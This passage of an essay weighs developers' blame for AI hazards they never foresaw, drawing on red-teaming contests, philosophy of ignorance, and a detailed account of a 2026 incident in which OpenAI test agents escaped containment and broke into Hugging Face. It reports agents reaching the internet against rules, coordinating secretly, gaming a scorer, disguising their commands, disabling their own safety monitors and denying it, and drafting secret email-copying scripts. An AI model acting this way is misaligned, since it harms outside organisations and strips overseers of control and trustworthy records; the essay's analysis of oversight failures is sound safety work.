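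The rules also listed nine topics of interest, including deception, sabotage, and sandbagging (hiding abilities during a test). Weedon points out that topics like these are ways harm might arise, not the harms themselves. A pharmacist who could describe the patients at risk but not the flaw in the model would have had trouble entering.

OpenAI's red-teaming challenge drew more than 5,900 participants and over 600 entries, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). Some teams have published their work, including Lin, Lu and colleagues, who coin names for several ways the model fails in *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger’s Compliance, and More*, though a new name doesn't prove that the hazard is new. Judges also honoured work on familiar subjects. An entrant writing as ndurner reports in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge* that the jury praised his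 findings on sandbagging, one of the challenge's nine topics.

OpenAI said that every new issue could become a reusable test. But ndurner's account of the closing workshop, *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, mentions no changes OpenAI made in response. Weedon had asked for a report on which findings lead to changes, because without one outsiders can't tell a real safety measure from "accountability theater".

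### Calls in 2026

General calls from developers for unlisted hazards are hard to find in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened for applications in April, is another bug bounty. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* funds research on risks that arise when large numbers of AI agents from different organisations interact. The foundation expects to choose the projects in autumn 2026, so there are no results yet.

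That fund's subject is set in advance, but it is very close to C's hazard. Like *Agents of Chaos*, the announcement gives developers a reason to expect trouble between agents.

### After somebody has sent in the hazard

Suppose C had run an open call, and entry 412 of 600 had read, "Two assistants that write to each other all day may leave out details that people need." C could not then have claimed deep ignorance after the deaths, because it would have had a description of the hazard. If it had done nothing, its failure would look more like the failure over leaded petrol than the one over Freon.

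C might reply that nobody had read entry 412 properly, but it had invited the entries and so had every reason to read them. Such an oversight is quite possible in a large contest. If all 600 teams in the gpt-oss-20b challenge had submitted five findings each, the seven judges would have had 3,000 to assess in 16 days, or about 27 a day each. The real number was presumably smaller, and other staff may have helped.

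C has a duty to assess the hazard, but it could not have tested every plausible entry, and receiving a warning does not make it guilty of ignoring that warning. C could defend itself with a dated note recording who considered the entry, what they tested and why they set it aside. If the note contained only the word "unlikely", the families would have a strong case.

### Reasons not to ask

A cautious lawyer might conclude that C should never ask. Suppose that the product contains a hazard that will cause an accident unless C fixes it. C expects to pay damages of U if nobody warned it, and a larger sum, W, if somebody did and it failed to act. Let q be the chance that an entrant submits the hazard, and r the chance that C then recognises it and fixes it. Without a call C expects to pay U, and with a call it expects to pay

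(1 − q) × U + q × (1 − r) × W

The call therefore reduces the expected damages if

r > 1 − U / W

The decision depends on how likely C is to act on a warning, not on the chance that a stranger finds the hazard. If U is $20 million and W is $100 million, asking saves C money only if it would fix more than 80 per cent of the hazards it heard about. If ignorance were a complete excuse, U would be zero and a company that cared only about damages would never ask.

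So the objection correctly describes how a selfish company would behave, but it doesn't excuse the company. A company that avoids advice because it fears the answer knows what it is doing, so it could be blameworthy even under Rosen's strict theory. If courts took the same view and raised U to $70 million, the threshold would fall from 80 to 30 per cent.

That reply applies to companies that want to stay ignorant, and motives are hard to prove. A small firm may reasonably decide that it could not cope with 600 entries and would learn more from ten pharmacists. The three calls also provide little evidence that contests find deadly hazards nobody has described. It would therefore be harsh to blame a developer just for not holding one, but refusing to hear from any outsiders is much harder to defend.

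A company could also word its question so that the answers are unlikely to include bad news. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and argues that the instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal. This claim is partly an inference, because the paper's simulations measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many new kinds of harm they revealed. However, it is consistent with OpenAI's first challenge, which asked about malicious users and so left out accidents. A developer that publicizes having asked thousands of people should also have to show what it asked them.

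### Who can enter, and who finds out

The entry requirements exclude many of the people a developer most needs to hear from. A pharmacist has little use for credits to run OpenAI's models, and probably can't produce the reproducible experiments that the gpt-oss-20b challenge required or the scaling results that the Inverse Scaling Prize did. C could accept plain descriptions of worries and pay engineers to turn the best ones into tests. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety is planning a contest that requires no technical skill, for fiction about near-term futures with advanced AI (*Express interest for our upcoming fiction competition*). Stories may be good at showing who gets hurt, but someone would still have to work out what to test.

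Secrecy can remove much of the accountability that an open call creates. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* places all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a nondisclosure agreement, and the 2026 bounty does the same. This is sensible for biology, because a prompt that unlocks dangerous answers is itself dangerous. But if an accident followed, the public might never learn that somebody had warned the company. Other developers wouldn't learn of the hazard either, so they could still truthfully say that nobody had told them about it.

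The gpt-oss-20b rules suggest part of a solution. Teams kept their findings private until the deadline, and the organisers used dated edit records to settle who had found a flaw first. A developer could keep dangerous entries private for much longer while publishing a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code computed from the file that reveals nothing about its contents. After an accident, a court could check the file against the code to confirm that nobody had altered it. The developer would also have to give a copy to a regulator or another outsider, since a company that had ignored a warning might otherwise claim to have lost the file.

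## The 2026 agent break-ins as a test case

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got onto the internet, although OpenAI had tried to prevent this, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike C's hospital deaths, which are invented, this attack happened, and OpenAI has published a dated account of what its staff saw beforehand.

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could really do. Each agent had its own sealed-off virtual computer and was not allowed to contact the others.

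*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The three investigators work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI.

Most of the attackers hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how an automated scorer worked, not the answers themselves. They had already found a way to produce the hidden data without solving the task, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

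### What OpenAI's staff saw

The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives the following dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent leaves a file on a shared internal service, the first known case | 82 |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note there asking other agents for a missing file | 60 |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | 46 |
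| 27 June | Responders trace a security alert to the message board and advise that the test need not stop | 14 |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the service | 6 |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests | 4 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | |

On 5 July the responders took the service offline, then closed the security holes they knew about and rebuilt it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the leaders in charge did not know then that the message board existed, although an internal team had seen it in late May and other responders had traced it eight days before the shutdown. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July and soon built a new board.

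Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. A new security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its agents again. On 20 July it connected them to the attack, and on 21 July it told the public. That week, OpenAI evidently couldn't reliably spot an AI operating inside its network and shut it down fast. Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, says in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) that organisations should know whether they can do this.

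### How new the hazard was

An OpenAI spokesperson called the attack "an unprecedented incident" in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The company has an interest in that description, but outsiders have said similar things. In ITWeb's *Hugging Face incident charged up interest in agentic AI, say pros*, the security adviser Anna Collard says the agents found unknown flaws, divided up the work and kept going after recognising that it was out of scope. She says nobody had demonstrated such a capability before.

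Better evidence comes from *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), in which Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, lists five things she got wrong at the start. She assumed that a few agents had broken out separately or that one agent had launched several helpers. She suspected that reports of agents leaving each other notes were garbled, and she thought the agents wanted the answer keys. She also didn't expect them to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, or to try to falsify their own records.

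Cotra knew that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and she still guessed wrong about how and why. Someone trying to imagine the attack in January would have had even less information. However, she was looking for the most likely explanation of one event, while people in a premortem can list 20 possibilities and need only one to be useful.

The attack looks much less novel when described more broadly. AI systems have long engaged in "reward hacking", or getting a high score without doing the intended task. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* says METR documented models cheating on tests in 2025 and found that telling them not to made very little difference. The Hindustan Times reports that in December 2025 researchers working with ROME, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, described its unauthorised attempts to mine cryptocurrency and open a hidden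 connection to an outside computer.

Security specialists interviewed for Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) were surprised that AI companies lacked the controls to see agents leaving their test environment, but not that the agents had left.

OpenAI had imagined agents making unauthorised connections, since it built controls to stop them. It had also trained its models to cooperate through an official messaging tool, and it now believes that the unauthorised messaging grew out of this training. Someone in a premortem could easily have asked what would happen if the agents cooperated when they weren't supposed to.

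The attack was therefore like Freon only in its details, since apparently nobody had described hundreds of supposedly isolated agents attacking another company together to learn about a scorer. But OpenAI didn't need to imagine that to stop the test. It only needed to worry about agents in a hacking test reaching the internet, which it had foreseen and its staff had already seen. Most of the failure resembles cases where a company notices signs of a hazard and carries on, as Midgley did when lead affected his lungs.

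The advice of 27 June could also resemble the failure over leaded petrol, where people considered a hazard and dismissed it. OpenAI has not published the responders' reasons. The responders may have considered an attack on an outside company and judged it unlikely, or they may never have thought of it.

### Warnings that did not reach the right people

Different OpenAI employees knew different things, so it is a little misleading to say that "OpenAI" noticed the signs and carried on. The leaders who dealt with the outage apparently didn't have the warning from May. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) presents the case this way, and OpenAI agrees that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the attack.

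This excuses the leaders more than it excuses the company. Rosen's walker, Ed, had no reason to suspect there was a map in his backpack. OpenAI had a security team, monitoring tools and people on call because it expected employees to sometimes see things their leaders needed to know. It is now writing clearer rules about which behaviour staff must report, which teams must respond and who can stop a test.

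In a September article that Down To Earth republished, the management researchers Simon Blanchette and Emmanuelle Vaast connect the case to 50 years of research on organisations. Warnings are often scattered around a company and don't reach anyone in a form that prompts action. When no harm follows a warning, people start to treat it as evidence that the risk is tolerable. That might explain the decision of 27 June, since agents had by then been leaving messages for more than six weeks without any known harm to outsiders.

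Blanchette and Vaast want AI companies to train staff in "anticipatory thinking". For each test, a team would ask what the agent can reach, what it can change, and how the team would know if one of its assumptions had failed. If an agent gained access it shouldn't have, the team would ask what that access made possible, and what could follow from there. In late May, these questions would quickly have led the team to consider other companies' systems, because an agent that can hack and has reached the internet can try to hack almost anyone.

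In the 24 crisis simulations cited, teams that anticipated systematically made more relevant decisions than teams that only reacted. That is encouraging, but well-organised teams may simply be better at both anticipating and deciding. Training also wouldn't help if the trained people never heard about the warning.

A simple rule might have worked better in this case. If OpenAI had required staff to stop any test in which an agent reached the internet without permission, nobody on duty in May or June would have had to imagine where that access might lead. Whoever wrote the rule would have needed some imagination, but only a vague idea that such access could end badly.

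### Precautions that already existed

Some security practitioners think the emphasis on imagination is misplaced. A week after OpenAI's disclosure, Wright (2026) wrote in *Rogue AI?* that the attack relied on familiar tactics and that companies should concentrate on security fundamentals. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face rogue AI agent attack*, solomonh concludes that nobody should connect an AI test platform to the internet, even indirectly. Richard Ford of the security company Integrity360 told ITWeb that a restriction counts only if it holds while an agent is actively probing it.

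OpenAI replies that it had tested its containment, and that the agents escaped through flaws nobody had known about. It can't fairly be blamed for failing to repair flaws it didn't know existed. But the containment depended partly on the models not finding exploitable flaws in its software, and ExploitGym tests whether models can find and exploit such flaws. From late May, OpenAI's staff had also seen the containment fail.

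The company already used software to monitor the written reasoning of many of its models for signs of misconduct, but it didn't run that software on the tests that led to the attack.

Stricter isolation would have had drawbacks. OpenAI gave agents access to the shared service because many tasks required them to install software, and an agent that can't install anything may look less capable than it is. The practitioners were also speaking after the attack, when it was obvious which barrier had failed. Still, the idea that one barrier might fail and should be backed up by another was not new in security.

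### "With the benefit of hindsight"

OpenAI worded its main admission differently in two documents published on the same day. In the technical report, it wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while in the accompanying post it wrote that they "should have". Only with "should have" does OpenAI concede that somebody fell short, since "could have" means just that an earlier response was possible. The phrase about hindsight softens both versions because it suggests that the signals look important only now.

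That defence is reasonable for the earliest signs. A stray file in April and a note asking for missing data in May would have looked like minor oddities among a huge number of test records. The experiments on hindsight bias give good reason to distrust anyone who now finds these signs alarming.

The defence is much weaker for what the internal team saw in late May. OpenAI had already forbidden those agents to use the internet, so staff could tell that a barrier had failed without knowing anything about Hugging Face. By 5 July, responders also knew that agents had taken control of part of OpenAI's own systems. Restarting the tests two days later might have seemed reasonable to someone who believed this was an isolated problem that the repairs had fixed, but it would have been much harder to justify to someone who also knew about the events of May and June.

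Hindsight also affects OpenAI's claims about its remedies. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it also says it improved its monitors for the investigation using what it had learned from the attack, so tests on the same events may overstate how well they work. An alert also has to lead to action, which didn't happen on 27 June. Under the new procedure, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

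Almost everything known about the early signs comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from the company and saw more than a thousand unredacted records, but they had only six days on site and concentrated on 7–13 July. The events in May and OpenAI's own response were outside their remit, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Their findings are good evidence of how the agents behaved but can't establish what the internal team did with its observation in late May.

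METR wants independent investigators to look into the causes of such incidents. They would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. American states may also obtain the missing records. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that 15 states had earlier told it to preserve documents.

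### The hazards of testing for hazards

The tests that led to the attack were part of OpenAI's effort to be careful. They assessed a hazard already on OpenAI's list, so they were closer to B's testing than to C's open-ended search. But C's search could have gone wrong in a similar way. A developer that looks for hazards must also imagine how the search itself could harm other people.

Several choices that made ExploitGym a better measure of danger also made the test riskier to run. OpenAI switched off safeguards so they wouldn't hide what the models could do. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software it gives ordinary ChatGPT users, the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also let some agents work on a task for far longer than customers' agents can, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join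 the message board.

The difficulty of the tasks mattered too. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have been impossible. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. A hard test helps find the limits of a model's ability, but it also gives a persistent agent a reason to look for another way to pass. OpenAI now wants to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping.

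A dangerous test can also produce misleading results. In about 7 per cent of the records that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had successfully disguised some of their actions, for example by making it look as if they had run a different command. These were small trials aimed at the automated scorer, not at human readers. A developer relying on such records could still conclude that a model was safer or more skilled than it was.

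The decision rule for when to stop searching left out harm to outsiders. It can be extended so that a developer should continue only if

p × L > c + h

where h is the harm the search itself can be expected to cause, and p, L and c mean the same as before. In C's first week, the search averted an expected loss of $1 million and cost $200,000. If it also had a 1 in 500 chance of causing a break-in that did $500 million of damage, h would be another $1 million and C should not run it. But if C could spend $300,000 on isolation that made a break-in ten times less likely, the total would fall to $600,000 and the search would be worthwhile again.

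As with p and L, nobody can estimate h well for a hazard they haven't imagined. The example shows only that a dangerous search may be worth doing with better containment. These incidents are not a reason for developers to test less, since testing brought several of them to light.

C would face the same issue if it ran two copies of its email assistant together for six months. If the copies could send real email, they might order real drugs. C would need to invent hospitals and suppliers, use a mail system closed to the outside, and check that the copies hadn't found a way out of it. A premortem on the test plan would take very little time and carry no risk of a break-in.

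OpenAI's continuous red-teaming of its research systems could catch the next gap before another agent finds it, but the models doing the red-teaming are also skilled at hacking and instructed to get past barriers. Forrester's *An AI Security Facepalm* argues that companies must govern their evaluations as rigorously as the products they release.

Much regulation, however, applies only from a model's release. The Next Web points out that the European AI Act requires a company to report serious incidents once it has placed a model on the market. OpenAI had never released the research model that did most of the damage and did not intend to. A developer that promised to look for hazards before release could also look too late if a model can harm outsiders during testing.

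### After the first disclosure

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) published its first account of the attack. Since then, no developer that runs hacking tests on capable agents can plausibly say that it never imagined an agent attacking a real organisation during a test. Such a developer would have to defend how it assessed and responded to the hazard. OpenAI lost that excuse earlier, probably in late May and certainly by 5 July.

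The dates when other companies disclosed their incidents don't show whether they had been warned. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September. But *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the first three, disclosed on 30 July, happened in tests dating back to April. In April, Anthropic couldn't have learned from OpenAI's announcement, which came later. If someone had spotted and published the earliest of those incidents at the time, OpenAI might have had a public warning before its own staff saw anything.

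Anthropic's incidents also happened because staff had made the more ordinary mistake of connecting the tests to the internet. One model attacked a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Another uploaded a malicious software package to a public site. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that the package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Preventing this required checking that the tests were cut off from the internet, which takes less imagination than predicting a message board.

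Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also had agents break out of containment, as Axios reported by 11 August. Those reports also came after OpenAI's disclosure, but the incidents may have happened before it.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with a previous peak of 10.5 in March. Some of the increase may have come from people looking harder after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's own review kept finding more incidents, and in September the company disclosed that its agents had used US government websites in unexpected ways, though it found no sign that they had compromised the Securities and Exchange Commission's systems. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* reports that the research lab Transluce separately found a failed attempt to hack a Department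 of Education site, apparently by OpenAI's agents.

Two incidents in October clearly happened after the warning. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that, on 3 October, an agent told not to send workplace chat messages took this as permission to switch off alerts to the security team. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then denied doing so. Cotra had written in August that future agents might compromise the systems that monitor them, so the general hazard was on record. Probably no one had recorded the odd possibility that an agent would treat an instruction to send no messages as permission to turn off alerts. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

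On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in text. This time the company published the warning sign before anyone was harmed. A firm like C, which sells an assistant that handles hospitals' email, would now have to test for this behaviour.

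## What blame remains when the search is known to be incomplete

C could add a test for secret email copying, along with tests for everything else that went wrong in 2026, and its list of hazards would still be incomplete. C would know this, because research on hazard searches shows that careful teams miss a great deal. That knowledge may leave C open to blame even for a hazard it could not have imagined. The argument has four steps:

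1. Every available method of looking for unlisted hazards misses some of them.
2. A developer that uses these methods with reasonable care knows this.
3. The developer therefore knows that its product probably has hazards that are not on its list.
4. If it releases the product anyway, it chooses to expose people to a known risk, even though it can't name any of the hazards involved.

If the argument works, C can't plead deep ignorance. C didn't know about the missing units, but it knew it was probably missing something, so it has to justify the release as it would any other risk with patients' lives.

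Guerrero offers some support for this. He distinguishes people who have never thought about a question, people who have thought about it and reached a false belief, and people who have thought about it and don't know what to believe. Only the last group are "taking a chance" when they act. If someone had asked C's managers the day before the release whether the assistant had an undiscovered deadly flaw, a sincere "no" would mean they were just mistaken, while "we don't know" would mean the release was a gamble. Guerrero also points out that a person can be blameless for their ignorance and still be wrong to act on it. C could therefore have been wrong to release the assistant even if its search was faultless.

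The argument does not treat C worse than A, which never looked for hazards and never learned how much such searches miss. A was unaware of even more than C was, and it could have found that out in an afternoon's reading.

### Do more hazards remain?

The third step needs the most support, because hazards that teams missed in other products don't prove that this product has any left. The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford makes a similar inference about scientific theories. Scientists often accept a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if they have thought of all the serious ones. Stanford argues in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, that they usually haven't. As physicists moved from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes', Newton's and today's, the evidence available at each stage also supported later theories that nobody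 had yet conceived. Stanford infers that today's best theories probably have unconceived rivals too.

One of Stanford's examples is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity, which Sample (2015) describes in *Stanford's Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations*. Darwin proposed in 1868 that every part of a parent's body produces tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive cells and pass on the parent's features. In 1875 Francis Galton suggested that parents and children resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material. Stanford finds no sign that Darwin considered and rejected this simpler idea, which apparently never occurred to him.

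A search for hazards is also a process of elimination. C's staff list the ways the assistant could fail, test for each one, fix what they can and conclude that the product is safe enough. If Darwin could overlook a simple alternative while working hard on the problem, C's staff could easily do the same. Stanford (2015) stresses in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* that he is extrapolating a pattern in scientists, not in theories. Better theories therefore don't answer him unless scientists have also become better at thinking of alternatives.

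The main reply, from the philosophers Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith, is that a community can succeed where its members fail. Galton thought of the alternative Darwin had missed only seven years after Darwin published. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, adds that being bad at finding something is no evidence that it is there, just as being bad at spotting tigers doesn't mean there are always tigers nearby. He also considers Stanford's sample biased, because it consists of theories that scientists later replaced. If each field has only a few plausible theories, history would look just as Stanford describes, and scientists might by now have found nearly all of them.

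The point about communities is little comfort to C's customers, because scientists worked out how chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone only 44 years after the refrigerant went on sale. Ruhmkorff's point about tigers is more serious. People compile histories of accidents from products that went wrong, but many other products have been in use for decades without causing unexpected harm.

But C can get evidence about its own product by comparing the lists of two separate teams. A low overlap, like the 17 per cent in the hospital antibiotics study, is direct evidence that some hazards remain unfound. Stanford can't offer such evidence for unconceived rivals to current theories. His history of science is more useful as a warning about hazards that both teams would miss for the same reason.

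A developer might still insist that critics name a specific hazard before objecting. This works badly for a product, because the first person able to name the hazard may be a doctor whose patient has just died. Philip Kitcher, another philosopher of science, makes a similar demand of people who doubt established theories. He asks them to "give us a rival explanation", and says scientists will then consider how serious it is. That is sensible when people can keep using a theory until a better one appears.

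Ruhmkorff rejects Stanford's induction but accepts that full belief in a theory seems to need some reason to think serious rivals are unlikely. In a later paper, *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, he says the main challenge for those who believe current theories is to provide evidence that such rivals are unlikely. Similarly, C doesn't have to prove that no hazards remain, but it needs a reason to act as though none do.

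### What sort of risk C knows about

The word "risk" in the fourth step is ambiguous. Placani and Broadhead, in *Risk and Responsibility in Context*, reproduce Hansson's list of five meanings. C knows about a risk in one of these senses, an unwanted event that may or may not happen. In another, people decide "under risk" only when they know the probabilities, and C doesn't know them.

C could treat the probability as its own degree of belief, but its managers might disagree widely. It could instead look for a frequency. If 2 of the last 100 hospital software products had killed someone through an unlisted fault, the risk would be 2 per cent. But very few of those products would be AI agents that write to other AI agents, and among those few there might be no deaths or several. C therefore has only a rough idea of the risk, which is enough to justify cheap precautions but not to calculate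 exactly how many it needs.

Philosophers also disagree about how specifically a person must foresee a result to deserve blame for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a teacher who knows she should prepare for class but doesn't, and then answers an important question wrongly. She didn't foresee that question, but it seems enough for blame that she could foresee misleading her students about something. Michael Zimmerman and some others require foresight of the particular result, and the article raises the question of whether foreseeing "something bad" would be too vague.

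C's case is closer to the teacher's than to the vague one. C knew that hospitals would order drugs with the assistant, so it could foresee that an unlisted fault might send a patient the wrong dose. If the assistant had hurt people in a way unrelated to drugs or hospitals, C's general worry would be a much weaker reason to blame C for that harm.

### What C could have done wrong

Taking a known risk is not always wrong, so critics need a further reason to blame C. They might find one in how C searched, used the results, released the product or dealt with its industry's habits.

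The best evidence that C designed its search to find little would be documents from the planning stage. If a tester had proposed running two copies together and a manager had removed the idea because it might delay the launch, that would count heavily against C. Reviewers could also measure how well the search worked by secretly planting faults in the product. If the testers found only two of ten planted faults, they probably missed most of the real faults that were about as hard to find. A poor score doesn't prove bad faith, but a company that saw the score and changed nothing would need a good explanation. Finding all ten would be weaker evidence in C's favour, because reviewers can plant only faults they have already thought of.

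Guerrero describes a dogsitter who has read Descartes and believes that dogs can't feel pain. He keeps rolling a heavy wheelbarrow over a sleeping dog's tail because the other route is slightly longer. The dog seems to be in great pain every time, and magazines on his coffee table explain that dogs feel pain. He has thought about checking but hasn't bothered. A company can ignore test results in the same way if its staff have decided in advance that odd messages are harmless. Evidence of this would include repeated reports of the same oddity and an explanation that nobody tested. In OpenAI's case, the critical evidence is that staff saw agents reach the internet weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

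**No safeguards against unnamed hazards.** Some precautions work without anyone knowing what will go wrong. C could have used several:

| Safeguard | How it could limit harm from the missing units | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Only a few hospitals use the assistant at first | The harm appears after the trial ends |
| Reversibility | C can switch the assistant off, and hospitals can still order by hand | The harm continues after the product has gone |
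| Monitoring | Pharmacists report every order that puzzles them | Nobody records the thing that is going wrong |
| Safety margins | A pharmacist must approve any unusually large dose | The harm has nothing to do with large doses |
| Insurance | Families receive money even if C goes bankrupt | The policy excludes hazards that nobody has described |

Insurance doesn't prevent deaths by itself, though an insurer may demand other precautions before it sells a policy. Safety margins are useful for AI models too. Stelling and colleagues recommend that developers leave a margin when setting the thresholds for stronger protections, because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly.

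All these safeguards work best when the harm is quick, visible and easy to trace. They would have done little about Freon. The ozone damage took decades to build up, so a trial in one city would have looked like a complete success. The gas already in the air would also have kept doing damage after sales stopped. With the missing units, a trial would have to last for months.

To establish this kind of fault, critics would need C's release plan and some evidence of what each safeguard would have cost at the time. To blame C for the deaths as well as its carelessness, they would also need to show that one of these safeguards would probably have prevented the deaths.

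In reply to Forber and Godfrey-Smith, Stanford argues that modern scientific communities may be worse than older ones at finding unorthodox ideas. Before the mid-nineteenth century, most scientists lived on private wealth, patronage or another job, so they could pursue eccentric theories. Professional scientists' jobs and grants depend on what their colleagues think of their work. Stanford cites an experiment in which reviewers rated made-up studies of conventional treatments above studies of unorthodox ones, although the evidence was equally strong. He also cites models by Kevin Zollman in which a community that shares information more freely agrees sooner but is more likely to settle on a mistake.

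None of this measures how many theories modern scientists miss, and larger communities also have advantages. But AI developers seem to have a similar problem, since most of their safety frameworks focus on the same few hazards. Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies judge a model's risk partly by what competitors have released, which could lower standards across the industry.

It is harder to decide who deserves blame for a shared blind spot. Suppose that testing large groups of agents together for a year would cost $12 million, and that each of 12 developers expects the results to save it $2 million. No developer would gain by paying for the whole programme alone, but if they split the cost equally, each would pay $1 million and expect to save $2 million. It would be unreasonable to blame a small firm like C for not paying the full $12 million. It would be easier to blame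 a developer that refused to pay its $1 million share, or that never told anyone about a gap its own staff had noticed. Evidence of either failure would be in correspondence between companies, rejected proposals and internal notes acknowledging that everyone tests one copy at a time.

### Objections

One objection is that everything people do, including doing nothing, has risks they haven't thought of. If C held the assistant back, hospital staff would go on misreading handwritten orders, and patients might die as a result. If knowing that unknown risks exist were enough for blame, everyone would be to blame all the time.

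That is a good reason to reject a ban on products with unlisted hazards, since it would rule out every product. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think that to be blamed, a person must foresee an increase in the risk, not just some chance of harm. Evidence that two teams missed many of each other's hazards gives C a reason to think the release would increase the risk from unlisted faults. The old way of ordering has hazards too, but hospitals have used it for decades, so most of its hazards have had time to show up. The objection is stronger when inaction is also dangerous and unfamiliar, as when doctors must decide whether to use a new drug in a new epidemic. Even then, C has options between releasing the assistant everywhere and not releasing it at all.

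Another objection is that blame requires a specific fault, so it isn't enough to say "C should have done more." This seems right, but the critics need to name only a fault in C's conduct, not the hazard it missed. "You released it to 1,000 hospitals on the same day with no way to report problems" is specific, and they could have made that complaint before anyone had heard of the missing units.

Some philosophers accept duties that people can't fulfil. Sample discusses Richard Feldman's view that a tenant ought to pay the rent even if she doesn't have the money, and that people who take on a role can have similar duties. Scientists may then have a duty not to accept a theory just because their time and place kept them from thinking of its rivals, although nobody could fully manage that. A developer might likewise have a duty to find every serious hazard because it chose to be a developer.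 But a tenant who lost her job through no fault of her own doesn't deserve blame for missing the rent, even though she still owes it. The comparison therefore supports making developers pay for the harm more than it supports blaming them. Sample leaves open whether people should blame past scientists for such failures or expect less of scientists.

Defenders of C could also concede that C took a known risk but argue that it was entitled to. Drivers expose pedestrians to a small risk every day, and most people accept this because almost everyone benefits from roads. Consent can also justify a risk, even one that nobody can describe in detail. Volunteers in the first trial of a drug agree to risk side effects that nobody has discovered yet.

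This is the best defence of a careful developer, but to show that it applies, C would need to say how much risk it was willing to accept and who would benefit. Stelling and colleagues gave all 12 companies in their audit less than 25 per cent for defining the largest risk they would accept, so even the leading developers would find this hard. The people who benefit may also not be the people at risk. A hospital that saves money on clerks may consent to the assistant, but the patients bear the risk of a wrong dose. The hospital's consent also counts for little if C never disclosed that its search was incomplete.

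Rosen and Zimmerman object more basically that all blame must go back to a choice the person believed was wrong at the time. Zimmerman thinks such choices are rarer than most people suppose, and Rosen thinks they are very hard to detect because people about to do wrong often talk themselves out of their doubts first. If C's managers believed they ought to start with 20 hospitals but released the assistant everywhere to meet a deadline, even Rosen and Zimmerman could blame them. If the managers had persuaded themselves the night before that a trial was unnecessary, they would have an excuse in their view, and outsiders could hardly tell which had happened.

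No reply is likely to convert someone who holds this view, but the view excuses C less than it seems to. Hartford points out that it can demand a great deal from people who realise they have a serious duty to find out more, and a manager who has an estimate of the missing hazards may well be one of them. Zimmerman also wrote later that he had meant to describe only one form of blameworthiness, the kind that supposedly justifies punishment, so people could accept his theory and still criticise C's managers in other ways.

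C could also make its managers' beliefs easier to establish. Before each release, it could require them to sign a short statement of how many hazards probably remain and why they think the release is justified anyway. Dishonest managers could sign a false statement, but they would find it harder to avoid thinking about the question.

### If a third of the hazards are unlisted

Suppose C hires two outside teams before releasing its assistant. One finds 45 hazards and the other finds 30, with 15 on both lists. The overlap suggests a total of 90 (45 × 30 / 15). The teams found 60 different hazards between them, so about 30, or a third of the total, are still unlisted.

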